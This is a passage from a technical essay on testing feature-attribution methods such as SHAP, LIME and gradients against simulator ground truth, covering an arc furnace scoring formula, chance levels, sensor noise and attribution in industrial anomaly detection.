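even if it orders the other five perfectly. LIME's 0.70 on that problem was therefore close to the maximum. In the sparse problem each class score uses only two or three inputs, so the ceiling falls to 0.52 or 0.62, and SHAP's 0.51 is much better than it looks. Patel avoided adding ties on the attribution's side by switching off a default setting of the SHAP program that can return exact zeros.

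A score also needs a chance level, the score that a meaningless attribution would get. Liu and colleagues measured it by including a method that returns random numbers. Its correlation with the true Shapley values was 0.004, against 0.93 for the best method. They also tested monotonicity, which adds the inputs in order of their scores and checks whether the changes in output follow the same order. On this test, random numbers scored 0.525, the best method scored only 0.562, and LIME scored 0.517, which is below random. Discarding signs can raise the chance level. If all the scores are positive and spread evenly between 0 and 1, two unrelated lists with many inputs have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

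In that test, breakDown scored best on monotonicity but had the worst correlation with the true Shapley values, at $-0.127$. Liu and colleagues explain that breakDown picks inputs greedily by their effect on the output, which is close to what monotonicity checks. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) likewise found that how a faithfulness measure ranks methods depends on how its mechanism relates to theirs. In *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, rankings by infidelity and by monotonicity did not correlate with rankings by other faithfulness measures.

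### How the arc furnace score works

Kantz and colleagues needed one score for methods that return sensitivities and methods that return contributions. For case $i$ and input $j$, they first multiply the attribution $w_{ij}$ by the input's value $x_{ij}$. They then rescale the products within the case so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1:

$$\tilde w_{ij} = w_{ij}\,x_{ij}, \qquad \bar w_{ij} = \frac{\tilde w_{ij} - \min_k \tilde w_{ik}}{\max_k \tilde w_{ik} - \min_k \tilde w_{ik}}$$

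The same two steps turn the simulator's derivatives into $\bar w^*_{ij}$. The score is 1 minus the mean squared difference over the $d$ inputs and $n$ cases:

$$s = 1 - \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \frac1d \sum_{j=1}^d \big(\bar w_{ij} - \bar w^*_{ij}\big)^2$$

Multiplying each gradient by its input puts every attribution in the output's units, because degrees per kilowatt times kilowatts gives degrees. It also makes the result depend on where the input's scale has its zero. A melt at 1,600 degrees Celsius is at 1,873 kelvin, so the product for that input is about a sixth larger in kelvin than in Celsius.

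The rescaling removes differences in overall size, but afterwards a zero no longer means "no effect". If the products are $(4, -3, 1, 0)$, as in the example above, they become $(1, 0, 0.57, 0.43)$. The solids feed, which has no effect, gets 0.43, and lance oxygen, the second strongest influence, gets 0. An attribution with products of $(14, 7, 11, 10)$, which adds 10 to every entry, would get a perfect score.

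### Two inputs: only the order counts

The formulas have further consequences that Kantz and colleagues do not derive. With two inputs, the larger product always becomes 1 and the smaller 0. A case therefore scores 1 if the attribution ranks the inputs correctly and 0 if it reverses them. The final score is the share of cases ranked correctly, and guessing gives 0.5.

Kantz and colleagues measured the chance-level score only on their two-input formula. In one check they gave the trained models random inputs to explain, and in another they trained the models on random inputs. Most scores were close to 0.5, and the researchers put the baseline at about 0.55. The exception was the neural network trained on random inputs, for which the effect-based methods scored around 0.75, with a wide spread. These methods put the inputs in the right order about three quarters of the time, although the network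 could have learned nothing about the formula.

The multiplication may be part of the reason, since it gives the attribution and the truth a common factor. One example is the process $f = 2x_1 + x_2$, with independent, normally distributed inputs of mean zero and equal variance. A method that ignores the model and always returns $(1, 1)$ would give the products $(x_1, x_2)$, while the true ones are $(2x_1, x_2)$. The two orders differ only when $x_2$ lies between $x_1$ and $2x_1$, which happens in about 10% of cases, so this method would score 0.90.

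### More inputs: chance rises

With more than two inputs, most rescaled values lie somewhere between 0 and 1, and two unrelated values in that range are seldom far apart. Suppose that in each case one input sits at 0, one sits at 1, and the remaining $d - 2$ fall anywhere in between with equal probability. If the attribution is unrelated to the truth, the expected score is

$$s_{\text{chance}} = 1 - \frac{d+4}{6d}$$

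This gives 0.5 for two inputs. The furnace data contain six settings and four auxiliary readings, so chance is roughly 0.72 if only the settings count and 0.77 if all ten inputs do. The exact level depends on how the values are spread. If one randomly chosen input dominates each list and the others are close to zero, chance is 0.72 for six inputs and 0.82 for ten.

A furnace score of 0.75 would thus look like a clear success beside the published baseline of 0.55, yet it could be no better than chance. Measuring the level on the furnace data themselves would settle the matter. The researcher can shuffle each attribution among the inputs before the multiplication, compute the score again and report both results. A constant attribution is a second useful check, because shuffling would not expose an empty method like the one that returned $(1, 1)$. A further step puts tests with different numbers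 of inputs on one scale:

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{s - s_{\text{chance}}}{1 - s_{\text{chance}}}$$

With six inputs, a score of 0.86 becomes 0.5, half of the way from chance to perfect.

### SHAP gets the input value twice

The multiplication turns a sensitivity into something like a contribution. SHAP already returns a contribution, so for SHAP the input value enters twice. For $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ at the point $(2, 3)$:

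| | Attribution | Times the input | Rescaled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | (2, 1) | (4, 3) | (1, 0) | – |
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (4, 3) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Exact SHAP, background mean of zero | (4, 3) | (8, 9) | (0, 1) | 0 |

SHAP's answer, $(4, 3)$, equals the list that the score uses as the truth before rescaling. It fails only because the score multiplies it by $(2, 3)$ again.

This point is not unusual. In a linear model with weights $w_j$, the true products are $w_jx_j$ and SHAP's products are $w_jx_j^2$. Changing the sign of every input reverses the order of the true products but leaves SHAP's unchanged. With two inputs, exact SHAP therefore gets the order right at one of the points $x$ and $-x$ and wrong at the other, ties aside. If the inputs are spread symmetrically around zero, exact SHAP scores 0.5, which is chance level, even on a problem where the constant attribution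 $(1, 1)$ scores 0.90.

The versions that Kantz and colleagues used do contain the input value. For neural networks, they chose Gradient SHAP. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a sleep medicine study, describes this method as essentially an average gradient weighted by the distance between input and baseline. Kantz and colleagues ran LIME with its default settings, so its weights probably described bins of input values, and multiplying those weights by the input value does not give a contribution either.

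On the two-input formula, neither SHAP nor LIME recovered the true sensitivities, even without noise. That formula has squared terms, so the exact 0.5 may not apply to it, but the extra factor is still there. Kantz and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to a metric that favors effect-based methods, and partly to additive methods not measuring effects. Both reasons are sound, but we cannot tell from the score how much each contributes, so it is weak evidence for ranking SHAP or LIME below the gradient methods.

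### Comparing each method with what it claims to estimate

For the first of those reasons, Kantz and colleagues cite *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019), which recommends comparing sensitivities and contributions separately because they capture different aspects of a model. Yeh and colleagues took the distinction from *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017). In that paper's example of two investments, the one with the higher return contributed less to the final capital, so a test that scored sensitivities and contributions against the same list of true values would mark a correct answer as wrong.

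A fair test therefore computes a separate true answer for each quantity. For the gradient and SmoothGrad, this is the simulator's derivative, with every input on a common scale. For SHAP, it is the simulator's Shapley value, computed with the same background distribution. For integrated gradients, it is the same integral, computed with the simulator's gradients and the same baseline. In the example above, SHAP's $(4, 3)$ would match the true answer exactly.

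Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, applied this principle when comparing eight Shapley definitions, each with its own way of filling in absent inputs. They checked their fast approximations of each definition against a reference computed for that definition. If they had used one reference for all eight, a difference in definition would have looked like an error. With absent inputs set to zero, the approximation found the right top input in 90% of cases.

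In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) state the general rule that disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share their baseline, their treatment of absent inputs and their other settings. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) requires all the methods in a comparison to explain the same function of the input. If one method explains an alarm's probability and another explains the raw score behind it, they may disagree even though both are right.

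Computing a simulator's true Shapley values can take a long time. Six settings have 64 subsets, so with a background of 100 taps, each state explained requires 6,400 simulated taps. The furnace simulator runs about 10,000 taps a week, so one state takes more than four days. Using a single baseline tap reduces this to 64 simulated taps per state, so 100 states can be explained in the same time, but SHAP must use the same baseline for the learned model. This method works only for settings, because the melt temperature is a result of the simulation and can't be held fixed while the settings change.

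A simpler way to fix the furnace score is to multiply only the sensitivities by the input and leave SHAP's output unchanged. This is exact for a linear process if the baseline is zero. For a nonlinear process, slope times input is not the contribution, as Katakam's $x_2^2$ term showed, so the score would again penalize SHAP for correct attributions.

Infidelity, which Kantz and colleagues suggest developing further, raises the same issue. Sarpong and Commey point out that the attribution with the lowest infidelity is a smoothed gradient, so raw contributions start at a disadvantage. SHAP can be included in the comparison because Yeh and colleagues show that, for one particular choice of random changes that replaces sets of inputs with a baseline of zero, the attribution with the lowest infidelity becomes the Shapley value once it is multiplied by the input. The contributions $(4, 3)$ therefore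 have to be divided by the inputs $(2, 3)$ before the check, whereas the furnace score multiplies them. Dividing gives $(2, 1)$ and an infidelity of zero.

An accurate attribution does not guarantee better decisions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, review cases with and without Shapley explanations. In 3,735 reviews, the explanations increased reviewers' confidence but not their accuracy, and the usual quantitative scores poorly predicted how clear people found the explanations.

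### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a method puts the right input first in 80 of 100 cases. If the cases are independent, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} \approx 0.08,$$

so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Reducing the margin to 4 points takes about 400 cases, and 2.5 points takes about 1,000.

Comparisons between methods need more care. If one method gets 80 of 100 cases right and another gets 85 right on a different 100, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, twice the difference. Testing both on the same cases helps because only the cases on which they disagree matter. Even then, if they disagree on five cases and the second method is right on all five, two equally good methods would produce a split that one-sided 1 time in 16. On Katakam's sparse problem, AGOP-IxG led SHAP by 0.516 to 0.511, with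 standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.004 over four random seeds. That lead is too small to separate them.

Cases from a simulator are often not independent. Taps from the same furnace run resemble one another, so 100 taps from five runs contain less information than 100 taps from 100 runs. If the correlation between results within a run is 0.3, the five runs are worth only

$$\frac{100}{1 + (20 - 1)\times 0.3} \approx 15$$

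independent cases, and the margin grows from 8 points to about 20. Kantz and colleagues repeated their evaluation 50 times, each time on a random tenth of the data. On average, each tap therefore appears in five evaluations. The spread over the repeats shows how much the result depends on the split, but the repeats do not add new furnace states.

Explaining the same case again does not add a case either. Patel explained each of 120 people's records several times, because SHAP and LIME both draw random samples, and computed the uncertainty by resampling people rather than individual explanations. The repeats showed how far the scores move when nothing has changed. When Patel replaced each person's age with a rounded value, SHAP's score for age moved by more than this random variation in all six versions of the test, but LIME's did in only two.

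## What input noise does to the score

A simulator records its inputs exactly, but a plant's thermocouples and flow meters have measurement error. An engineer can make the test more realistic by adding random noise to the simulated inputs. Noise in the training inputs changes the model that the attribution method explains. Noise in the input for a single prediction changes the point at which the method examines the model, but not the model itself. Some methods also use random sampling, so their scores vary even when the model and input stay the same.

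A test should vary one source of noise at a time, because varying each one measures something different. Training on noisy records and explaining clean ones shows how well a model can learn the process from poor sensors. Explaining a fixed model at noisy readings shows how far sensor error can change the ranking on an operator's screen. Explaining the same reading twice shows how large a difference between two explanations must be to count as evidence.

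### Noise flattens the fitted slope

Suppose the process is $y = \beta x$ and the sensor records $z = x + n$, where the noise $n$ has mean zero and is independent of $x$. The least-squares slope is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z, y)}{\mathrm{var}(z)} = \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{var}(x)}{\mathrm{var}(x) + \mathrm{var}(n)}$$

The noise increases the variance of the recorded input but not its covariance with the target, so the model's slope is too small. If $x$ is spread evenly between $-5$ and $5$, its variance is $10^2/12 = 8.33$. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 multiplies the slope by $8.33/9.33 = 0.89$, and noise with a standard deviation of 5 multiplies it by $8.33/33.33 = 0.25$. A gradient that matches this smaller slope is correct about the model, so the whole shortfall comes from the model rather than the attribution method.

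A more flexible model does not remove the bias. In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, Ting (2025) trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units on 1,000 points from $y = 2x$, with $x$ spread over the same range. When the noise was a third of the input's standard deviation, the predictions rose with the true values at about 0.9 of the correct rate. The rate fell to 0.5 when the noise equalled the standard deviation, and to 0.1 when it was about three times as large, as the formula predicts. More data cannot remove the bias, and in Ting's tests a stronger penalty on large weights did not either. Noise in the target is less harmful because it adds scatter but does not bias the slope.

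Ting corrects the bias by treating the true value of every input as an unknown and estimating these values together with the network's weights. The method requires the size of the errors in both the inputs and the target, and it works best when the input error is less than about half the spread of the input. A steelworks that calibrates its sensors regularly might have these error sizes.

The flattened slope is fine if the model is only used for forecasting. When the live readings also have noise of standard deviation 5, a model with the flattened slope explains 25% of the target's variance, whereas one with the true slope has a mean squared error three times that of always guessing the average. A model can therefore predict as well as its sensors allow and still understate the input's effect by a factor of four.

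Input noise flattens curved relationships more than straight ones. If $x$ is normally distributed and noise reduces the slope of a straight line to a fraction $\lambda$ of its true value, it reduces the coefficient of $x^2$ to a fraction $\lambda^2$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a linear term keeps half its effect and a squared term keeps a quarter. Adding the same amount of noise to every input can therefore change which input ranks first.

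### Noise moves credit to the cleaner sensor

When inputs are correlated, noise also moves credit between them. Let $x_1$ be the temperature at a probe in the melt and $x_2$ the temperature at a sensor in the furnace wall, both with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9. The target depends only on the melt, $y = x_1$. The probe has noise of variance 1 and the wall sensor has none. The fitted weights solve

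$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w_1 = 0.16, \quad w_2 = 0.76$$

The matrix holds the variances and covariance of the recorded inputs, and the right-hand side holds their covariances with the target. The model relies mainly on the wall sensor because its clean reading tracks the melt better than the melt sensor's noisy reading does. A faithful attribution therefore gives the wall sensor the most weight, even though nothing an operator changes at the wall affects $y$.

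A small amount of noise on the probe is enough to give the wall sensor the larger weight. For a correlation $r$, this happens once the noise variance exceeds $(1 - r^2)/r$, which corresponds to a noise standard deviation of 0.46 at $r = 0.9$ and 0.14 at $r = 0.99$. The range of 1,000 normally distributed readings is typically about 6.5 standard deviations, so these noise levels are roughly 7% and 2% of the range.

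The next table compares this case with one where both sensors are equally noisy. It shows $R^2$ (the share of the target's variance that the model explains) on clean readings. The last column is the score the gradient would get under the arc furnace formula. Guessing scores 0.5 under that formula when there are two inputs.

| Noise variance on $x_1$; on $x_2$ | Weights | $R^2$ | Furnace score |
|---|---|---|---|
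| 0; 0 | 1.00; 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1; 1 | 0.37; 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 1; 0 | 0.16; 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.18 |

In this example, equal noise on the inputs makes the ranking less clear but does not reverse it, and the attribution still does fairly well. Uneven noise reverses the ranking, and the attribution does far worse than guessing. The models in the two cases are almost equally accurate, so the steelworks could not detect the problem from accuracy on a test set.

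### The arc furnace experiment

Kantz and colleagues added noise to every training input in proportion to its range and left the target exact:

$$\tilde x_{ij} = x_{ij} + n_j, \qquad n_j \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\; l\,(\max_i x_{ij} - \min_i x_{ij})\big)$$

Here $l$ is the noise level. The paper does not specify whether the second term in the brackets is a standard deviation or a variance. Both inputs of the paper's quadratic test formula run from $-5$ to $5$, so a noise level of 0.5 makes this term 5. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 would reduce a straight-line slope to 0.25 of its true size, while noise with a variance of 5 would reduce it only to 0.63. The term is more likely a standard deviation, because if it were a variance, the relative noise on arc power would depend on whether the power was recorded in watts or kilowatts.

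In each of the 50 repetitions, they trained the models at a range of noise levels and explained them on a clean, held-out tenth of the data. In the 2024 workshop version, the models were linear regression, a neural network with three layers of 32 units, and XGBoost, which builds many decision trees one after another. The five attribution methods were the gradient, SmoothGrad, the local form of ALE, LIME and SHAP.

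The scores of the gradient, SmoothGrad and ALE depended strongly on how well the model predicted. On the quadratic formula, linear regression predicted poorly because a straight line cannot fit a target that depends on squares, and its attributions were also poor. XGBoost and the neural network did well at low noise, especially with ALE, and got worse as the noise increased. Their scores also fell with rising noise on the furnace data, while linear regression held up well under strong noise.

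Where linear regression predicted the furnace well, its attribution scores hardly changed with the noise level. This is probably partly because the rescaling in the scoring formula cancels any factor common to all the slopes. A model that understated every effect by a factor of four would still get a perfect score. The furnace test can therefore detect noise that changes the relative sizes of the effects, but not noise that shrinks them all by the same factor. An operator deciding how far to move a setting would want to know about that shrinkage.

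Unexpectedly, a little noise slightly improved the scores of all three models on the furnace data, most clearly with ALE. Kantz and colleagues suggest that the noise has a regularising effect, which makes the gradients more accurate averages. This is plausible for decision trees, because their output changes in steps whose positions depend on individual records, and adding noise to the records would make those positions matter less.

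Another possible explanation is that noise made the model rely less on the auxiliary readings. In the heated tank, a model that also used an intermediate temperature underestimated the sensitivity to heating. Noise on that reading makes it less useful, so the model puts more weight on heating, and its sensitivity to heating rises towards the simulator's value. The attribution score would then improve even though the model had become less accurate. In the furnace data the settings were noisy too, so the net effect is hard to predict. Adding noise to the slag and melt readings alone, and then to the settings alone, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

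SHAP and LIME also did worse than the other methods on the furnace. Noise cannot be the main cause, because both already scored low on the quadratic formula without noise, and the scoring formula puts them at a disadvantage.

In one sanity check, Kantz and colleagues trained the three models on the quadratic formula at a noise level of 0.05, then explained their predictions on random inputs. $R^2$ was below zero for all three models. SmoothGrad and ALE scored 0.62 for linear regression and 0.53 to 0.56 for the other two models, while SHAP scored 0.50 or 0.51 for all three. On this formula, a score that falls to the baseline of about 0.55 at high noise therefore means that the attributions no longer reflect the true effects. The checks don't provide a similar baseline for the furnace data.

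Kantz and colleagues also changed the models in the revised version of 26 September 2024. The new furnace results are for LightGBM, another boosted-tree program. The revision compares all three types of model only on the quadratic formula. LightGBM's scores also improve at first as noise is added, but the new furnace results do not show whether a neural network's scores would do the same.

The noise in the experiment is also simpler than a plant's. Every input gets the same noise level, which in the two-sensor example was the milder case. The errors are independent, so no two channels share a drift and no suppressor variable arises from it. And six of the furnace's inputs are settings, for which the plant knows the commanded value exactly. If the delivered oxygen scatters around the commanded rate $z$, the process is $y = \beta(z + e)$ with an error $e$ that is independent of $z$, and the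 fitted slope is

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(z, y)}{\mathrm{var}(z)} = \beta$$

This kind of error does not flatten the slope, so the experiment may exaggerate the damage to the settings and understate the risk that credit moves from a poor sensor to a good one.

### Wrong labels and repeated fits

The link between a model's accuracy and its attributions also depends on why the model is inaccurate. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, created two-input problems and flipped none, a quarter or half of the class labels. In one problem the label depends only on $x_1$. With a quarter of the labels flipped, a decision tree's accuracy fell from 100% to about 70%, close to the 75% that the true rule would achieve on such labels, but the tree still gave $x_1$ at least 97% of its built-in importance. The importance became arbitrary only when half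 the labels were flipped and so carried no information. The share given to $x_1$ then ranged from 0 to 69%.

Ayad and colleagues also compared six methods for explaining the trees. Label noise most affected Tree Interpreter, which follows a case down the tree and credits each split with the change in the average prediction. It least affected LIME and a related local method, but both gave too much credit to irrelevant inputs, so their stability doesn't show that they are accurate. The comparison with the truth is harder to interpret because the supposed truth first drops and then rises as the labels lose their information. For the problem above, Ayad and colleagues set the true importance of $x_1$ at 1 without noise, 0.25 with a quarter of the labels flipped, and 0.5 with half of them flipped.

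Even with perfect sensors and labels, two fits of the same type of model can credit different inputs. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, trace one cause to how boosted trees learn. Each new tree fits the errors left by the earlier ones. If two inputs are nearly identical, the first tree picks one more or less by chance, and the remaining errors slightly favour the same input. Over thousands of trees, this small advantage accumulates. In a simulated group of five inputs with equal true importance and correlations of 0.9, the share of credit given to the top input kept growing with the number of trees in a single model. The share stayed flat when Caraker and colleagues averaged over independently trained models with the same total number of trees.

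The stability score measures how consistent the SHAP rankings are between repeated runs. At a correlation of 0.9, it was 0.938 for one very large model and 0.958 for the usual practice of keeping the best single model. Averaging SHAP values over independently trained models raised it to about 0.977, whether the models differed only in their random seeds or also in their settings. On a breast cancer dataset, where several inputs measure the size of the same tumour, averaging over deliberately varied models raised the score much more, from 0.376 for the best single model to 0.925. A steelworks that explains only one boosted-tree model may be reporting a ranking that arose by chance in training, and checking this takes fairly little effort.

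Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, also vary the training records. They use the bootstrap, which draws a new training set of the same size from the existing records, with repeats allowed. They refit the model on each new set and compute SHAP values for the records left out, so that every input gets a distribution of importance scores. A single number then summarises the distribution for input $j$:

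$$\mathrm{RoSHAP}_j = (1 - P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

$P_{0j}$ is the share of refits in which input $j$ gets no credit, $m_j$ is the median of its non-zero scores, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of its scores. An input ranks high if it gets credit often, in large amounts and consistently.

The simulation used to test RoSHAP had 600 cases and 1,000 inputs, 10 of which carried information about a class label. RoSHAP ranked eight of those ten in its top 12 with either 1,000 or 10 refits, but its lowest-ranked informative input fell from 85th with 1,000 refits to 317th with 10. SHAP on a single fit ranked five in the top 12 and gave the strongest input a score of zero. That zero is a little suspicious because LIME ranked the same input second and the trees' own importance measure ranked it fifth, which would be odd if all three described the same fitted model. A dataset of 72 leukaemia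 patients and 7,129 gene measurements gives clearer evidence of instability. Three splits of the data each gave a perfect classifier, but their top three genes differed substantially.

Refitting can show which credit depends on chance, but not a bias that every refit shares. In the noisy melt probe example, 1,000 records would be enough to estimate the two weights, 0.16 and 0.76, to within about 0.01 and 0.02. Every bootstrap sample contains the same sensor noise, so nearly every refit would rank the wall sensor first. RoSHAP would give the wall sensor a higher score for this consistency, and averaging over many models would not return the credit to the melt. An engineer with a simulator can detect the error by training one model on clean inputs and another on noisy ones, then comparing the attributions from both with the true sensitivities.

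### Noise in the live reading

The furnace experiment explains only clean readings, but in a plant the sensors that supplied the training data also supply the live inputs. Live noise affects sensitivities and contributions differently. Take a model $f = x^2$ that has learned the process perfectly, and a reading $x + n$:

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(x + n)] = \mathbb{E}[2(x + n)] = 2x, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f(x + n) - f(0)] = x^2 + \mathrm{var}(n)$$

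At $x = 2$ with noise of variance 1, the gradient averages 4, the correct value, but the contribution from a baseline of zero averages 5 instead of 4. At $x = 0$ the true contribution is zero, but the contribution computed from noisy readings averages 1. Individual gradients have a standard deviation of 2, so a single one can easily mislead an operator.

Noise leaves the average gradient of $x^2$ unchanged only because the gradient is linear in $x$. For $f = x^3$, the average gradient rises by $3\,\mathrm{var}(n)$. The upward shift in the contribution disappears if SHAP uses a background distribution of equally noisy records, because the average output over the background also rises by $\mathrm{var}(n)$. A test of live noise should therefore draw its background from records that are as noisy as the plant's own.

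In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) measured how much noise of this kind reorders the inputs in three tabular datasets, about wine, dry beans and rice. They computed SHAP values for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on clean test inputs and again after adding noise of 2% to 20% of each input's standard deviation. Agreement between the two rankings, on a scale where 1 means the same order, averaged 0.74 for wine, 0.82 for beans and 0.88 for rice.

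The rankings changed most where the trees disagreed about the prediction. When Mikriukov and colleagues kept only the half of cases with the least disagreement, average agreement between rankings rose to 0.94 for beans and 0.97 for rice, but only to 0.78 for wine. They attribute the smaller gain to the subjective quality labels in the wine data, which leave the model uncertain almost everywhere. Measuring the spread of a random forest's tree predictions takes almost no extra computation, so a control room could use it to withhold rankings that a small sensor error might overturn.

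They also argue that explanations of the confident predictions are more faithful, because replacing the top-ranked inputs with typical values changed those predictions more. This argument is less convincing because they measured the change in log-odds. On that scale, a confident prediction starts further from the middle, so it can fall further however good the ranking is.

*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) defines robustness as giving similar explanations for similar inputs, and recommends testing it with small changes that keep the input typical of the data. That is sensible for a general check, but sensor errors are often independent of each other and can produce combinations of readings that the process itself never reaches. A test of live noise should include such combinations.

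High robustness is little evidence that an explanation describes the process correctly. The model with weights 0.16 and 0.76 is linear, so its gradient is the same at every reading, and live noise cannot change the ranking that puts the wall sensor first. An explanation can also change without being wrong. If the melt probe reads 20 degrees too high, the model's output responds to those 20 degrees, and a contribution that moves with them describes the model correctly. The simulator has both the true temperature and the erroneous reading, so an engineer can score the explanation against each.

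### When the same explanation comes out differently

LIME fits its straight line to a fresh random sample of points each time it runs, so, as Vascotto and colleagues point out, an input's weight can differ in size or even in sign between two runs on the same case. Kernel SHAP's results also vary when it samples the subsets of inputs. The plain gradient, Linear SHAP and Tree SHAP return the same numbers every time for a given model, reading and background.

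In Patel's comparison of November 2026, two runs of Kernel SHAP on the same census record typically changed the score for age by 0.09% of the total attribution, and two runs of LIME changed it by 0.44%. The rank correlation between runs was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Replacing ages with the midpoints of three broad bands changed LIME's ranking less than running it again did, with correlations of 0.986 or more. Patel used the same random samples before and after rounding, which makes small effects easier to see. A user who compared one LIME run before rounding with one run after it could not have told most of the effects from chance.

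If LIME's score drops slightly between noise levels of 0.05 and 0.10 in a simulator experiment, the engineer should check how much the score changes between two runs on the same model and the same clean cases before attributing the drop to the noise. The 50 repetitions of the furnace experiment do not show this, because each one also changed the training data and the evaluation cases, so the spread of the results combines all these sources of variation.

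Rerun variation is the easiest of these problems to fix, because more computing reduces it. Averaging $m$ independent runs reduces the variation by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$. Part of LIME's disadvantage in Patel's experiment comes from using fewer model evaluations. Each LIME explanation used 5,000, while Kernel SHAP tried 1,500 subsets with 40 background records each, or 60,000 evaluations. Twelve LIME runs would use about as many evaluations as one SHAP run, and averaging them would reduce LIME's variation from five times SHAP's to about one and a half times.

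## From a synthetic test to industrial anomaly detection

The arc furnace experiment was run only in a simulator, so it cannot show whether a high score there carries over to a working plant. Fung and colleagues come closer to showing this in a study of industrial alarms presented in February 2024. They tested the same attribution methods on a clean case with a known answer and then on 156 manipulations of sensors and actuators, 67 of them on real water systems. (Actuators are the pumps, valves and other devices through which a control system acts on the process.) The methods that did best in the clean test did worse than a much simpler rule in the realistic one.

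### The detector and the clean test

The detector is a neural network that has learned from normal operation to predict the plant's next state from the previous 50. Its error at time $t$ is the average over all $d$ readings:

$$\hat x_t = F(x_{t-50}, \dots, x_{t-1}), \qquad E_t = \frac1d \sum_{j=1}^{d} (x_{t,j} - \hat x_{t,j})^2$$

An alarm sounds when $E_t$ exceeds the 99.95th percentile of its values on normal data held out from training. Fung and colleagues trained three networks for each plant: a convolutional network (CNN), which detects short patterns in time, and two recurrent networks, a GRU and an LSTM, which pass information from one time step to the next.

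The simplest way to trace an alarm is to rank the readings by their raw errors, which are the terms of this sum. Kravchik and Shabtai had reported that the few largest errors indicated the right location in eight of ten attacks on a water treatment plant. Fung and colleagues compared ranking by raw error with eight attribution methods. These included the saliency map, which is input × gradient applied to the error $E_t$, and LEMNA, which was designed for security applications and fits a mixture of linear models around the input. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA can explain only one output at a time, so the researchers applied them to the prediction with the largest error.

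The clean test started with a window of 50 normal states and recorded the network's prediction as the plant's next state, which made the error exactly zero. It then shifted one input by two standard deviations, left everything else unchanged, and compared the new prediction with the recorded one. Only the shifted input can have caused the error, so a correct attribution ranks it first. The test repeated this for every input. The reference is the model ground truth, because the test changes the network's input and no plant reacts.

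One of the plants was SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. For its CNN, the shifted input ranked 2.6 on average with the saliency map, 2.6 with SHAP and 3.8 with LEMNA, but 16.4 with raw error. SWaT has 51 sensors and actuators (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*), so guessing would give an average rank of 26. The saliency map and LEMNA beat raw error in all nine combinations of plant and network, and SHAP beat it everywhere except on the simulated chemical plant. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did no better than the plain saliency map. Fung and colleagues suspect that no single baseline can represent normal operation well enough for integrated gradients.

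### The realistic test

The realistic test used SWaT, a water distribution system called WADI, and the Tennessee Eastman simulator. At each of the two water systems, the operators had replaced sensor or actuator values with false ones for a fixed period and recorded the plant's response. In the simulator, Fung and colleagues shifted each sensor and actuator by $-2$, 2, 3 or 5 standard deviations during a simulated 40-hour run. They lost 11 of the 100 runs because the process shut down.

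| Plant | Manipulations | Detected by the CNN; GRU; LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT (real) | 43 | 33; 20; 34 |
| WADI (real) | 24 | 15; 8; 15 |
| Tennessee Eastman (simulated) | 89 | 55; 58; 64 |

The score, AvgRank, is the average relative position of the manipulated sensor or actuator in the ranking:

$$\text{AvgRank} = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{r_i}{d_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is its place in case $i$ and $d_i$ is the number of sensors and actuators in that plant. Fung and colleagues explain the score as the share of the list that an operator has to go through before reaching the right entry. Lower is better, and guessing gives slightly more than 0.5. Dividing by $d_i$ lets us pool plants of different sizes, but it can make a method look better than it is in a large plant, because a score of 0.1 means about place 5 in SWaT and place 50 in a plant with 500 sensors.

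At the moment of the alarm, raw error averaged 0.14 to 0.19, depending on the network. SHAP averaged 0.19 to 0.22, the saliency map 0.22 to 0.26, and LEMNA 0.24 to 0.25. On the same scale, the clean results for the SWaT CNN were 0.05 for the saliency map and SHAP, 0.07 for LEMNA, and 0.32 for raw error. So the attribution methods got much worse in the realistic test, while raw error probably improved.

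Even raw error did less well than Kravchik and Shabtai's results on ten attacks had suggested. With the CNN, the manipulated component had the largest error in 39% of cases but was outside the top ten in 32%. Two simpler detectors that model each reading separately did worse still, with averages of 0.30 and 0.38. Fung and colleagues think this is because such detectors cannot recognise when one reading is merely following another, so every component that responds to the manipulation looks abnormal.

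### Why the order reversed

The clean test handicaps raw error in a way that a real manipulation does not. Suppose a detector watches a thermometer $x_1$ and a heater $x_2$, both measured in standard deviations from normal, and has learned that

$$\hat x_1 = 0.5\,x_1, \qquad \hat x_2 = -0.8\,x_1$$

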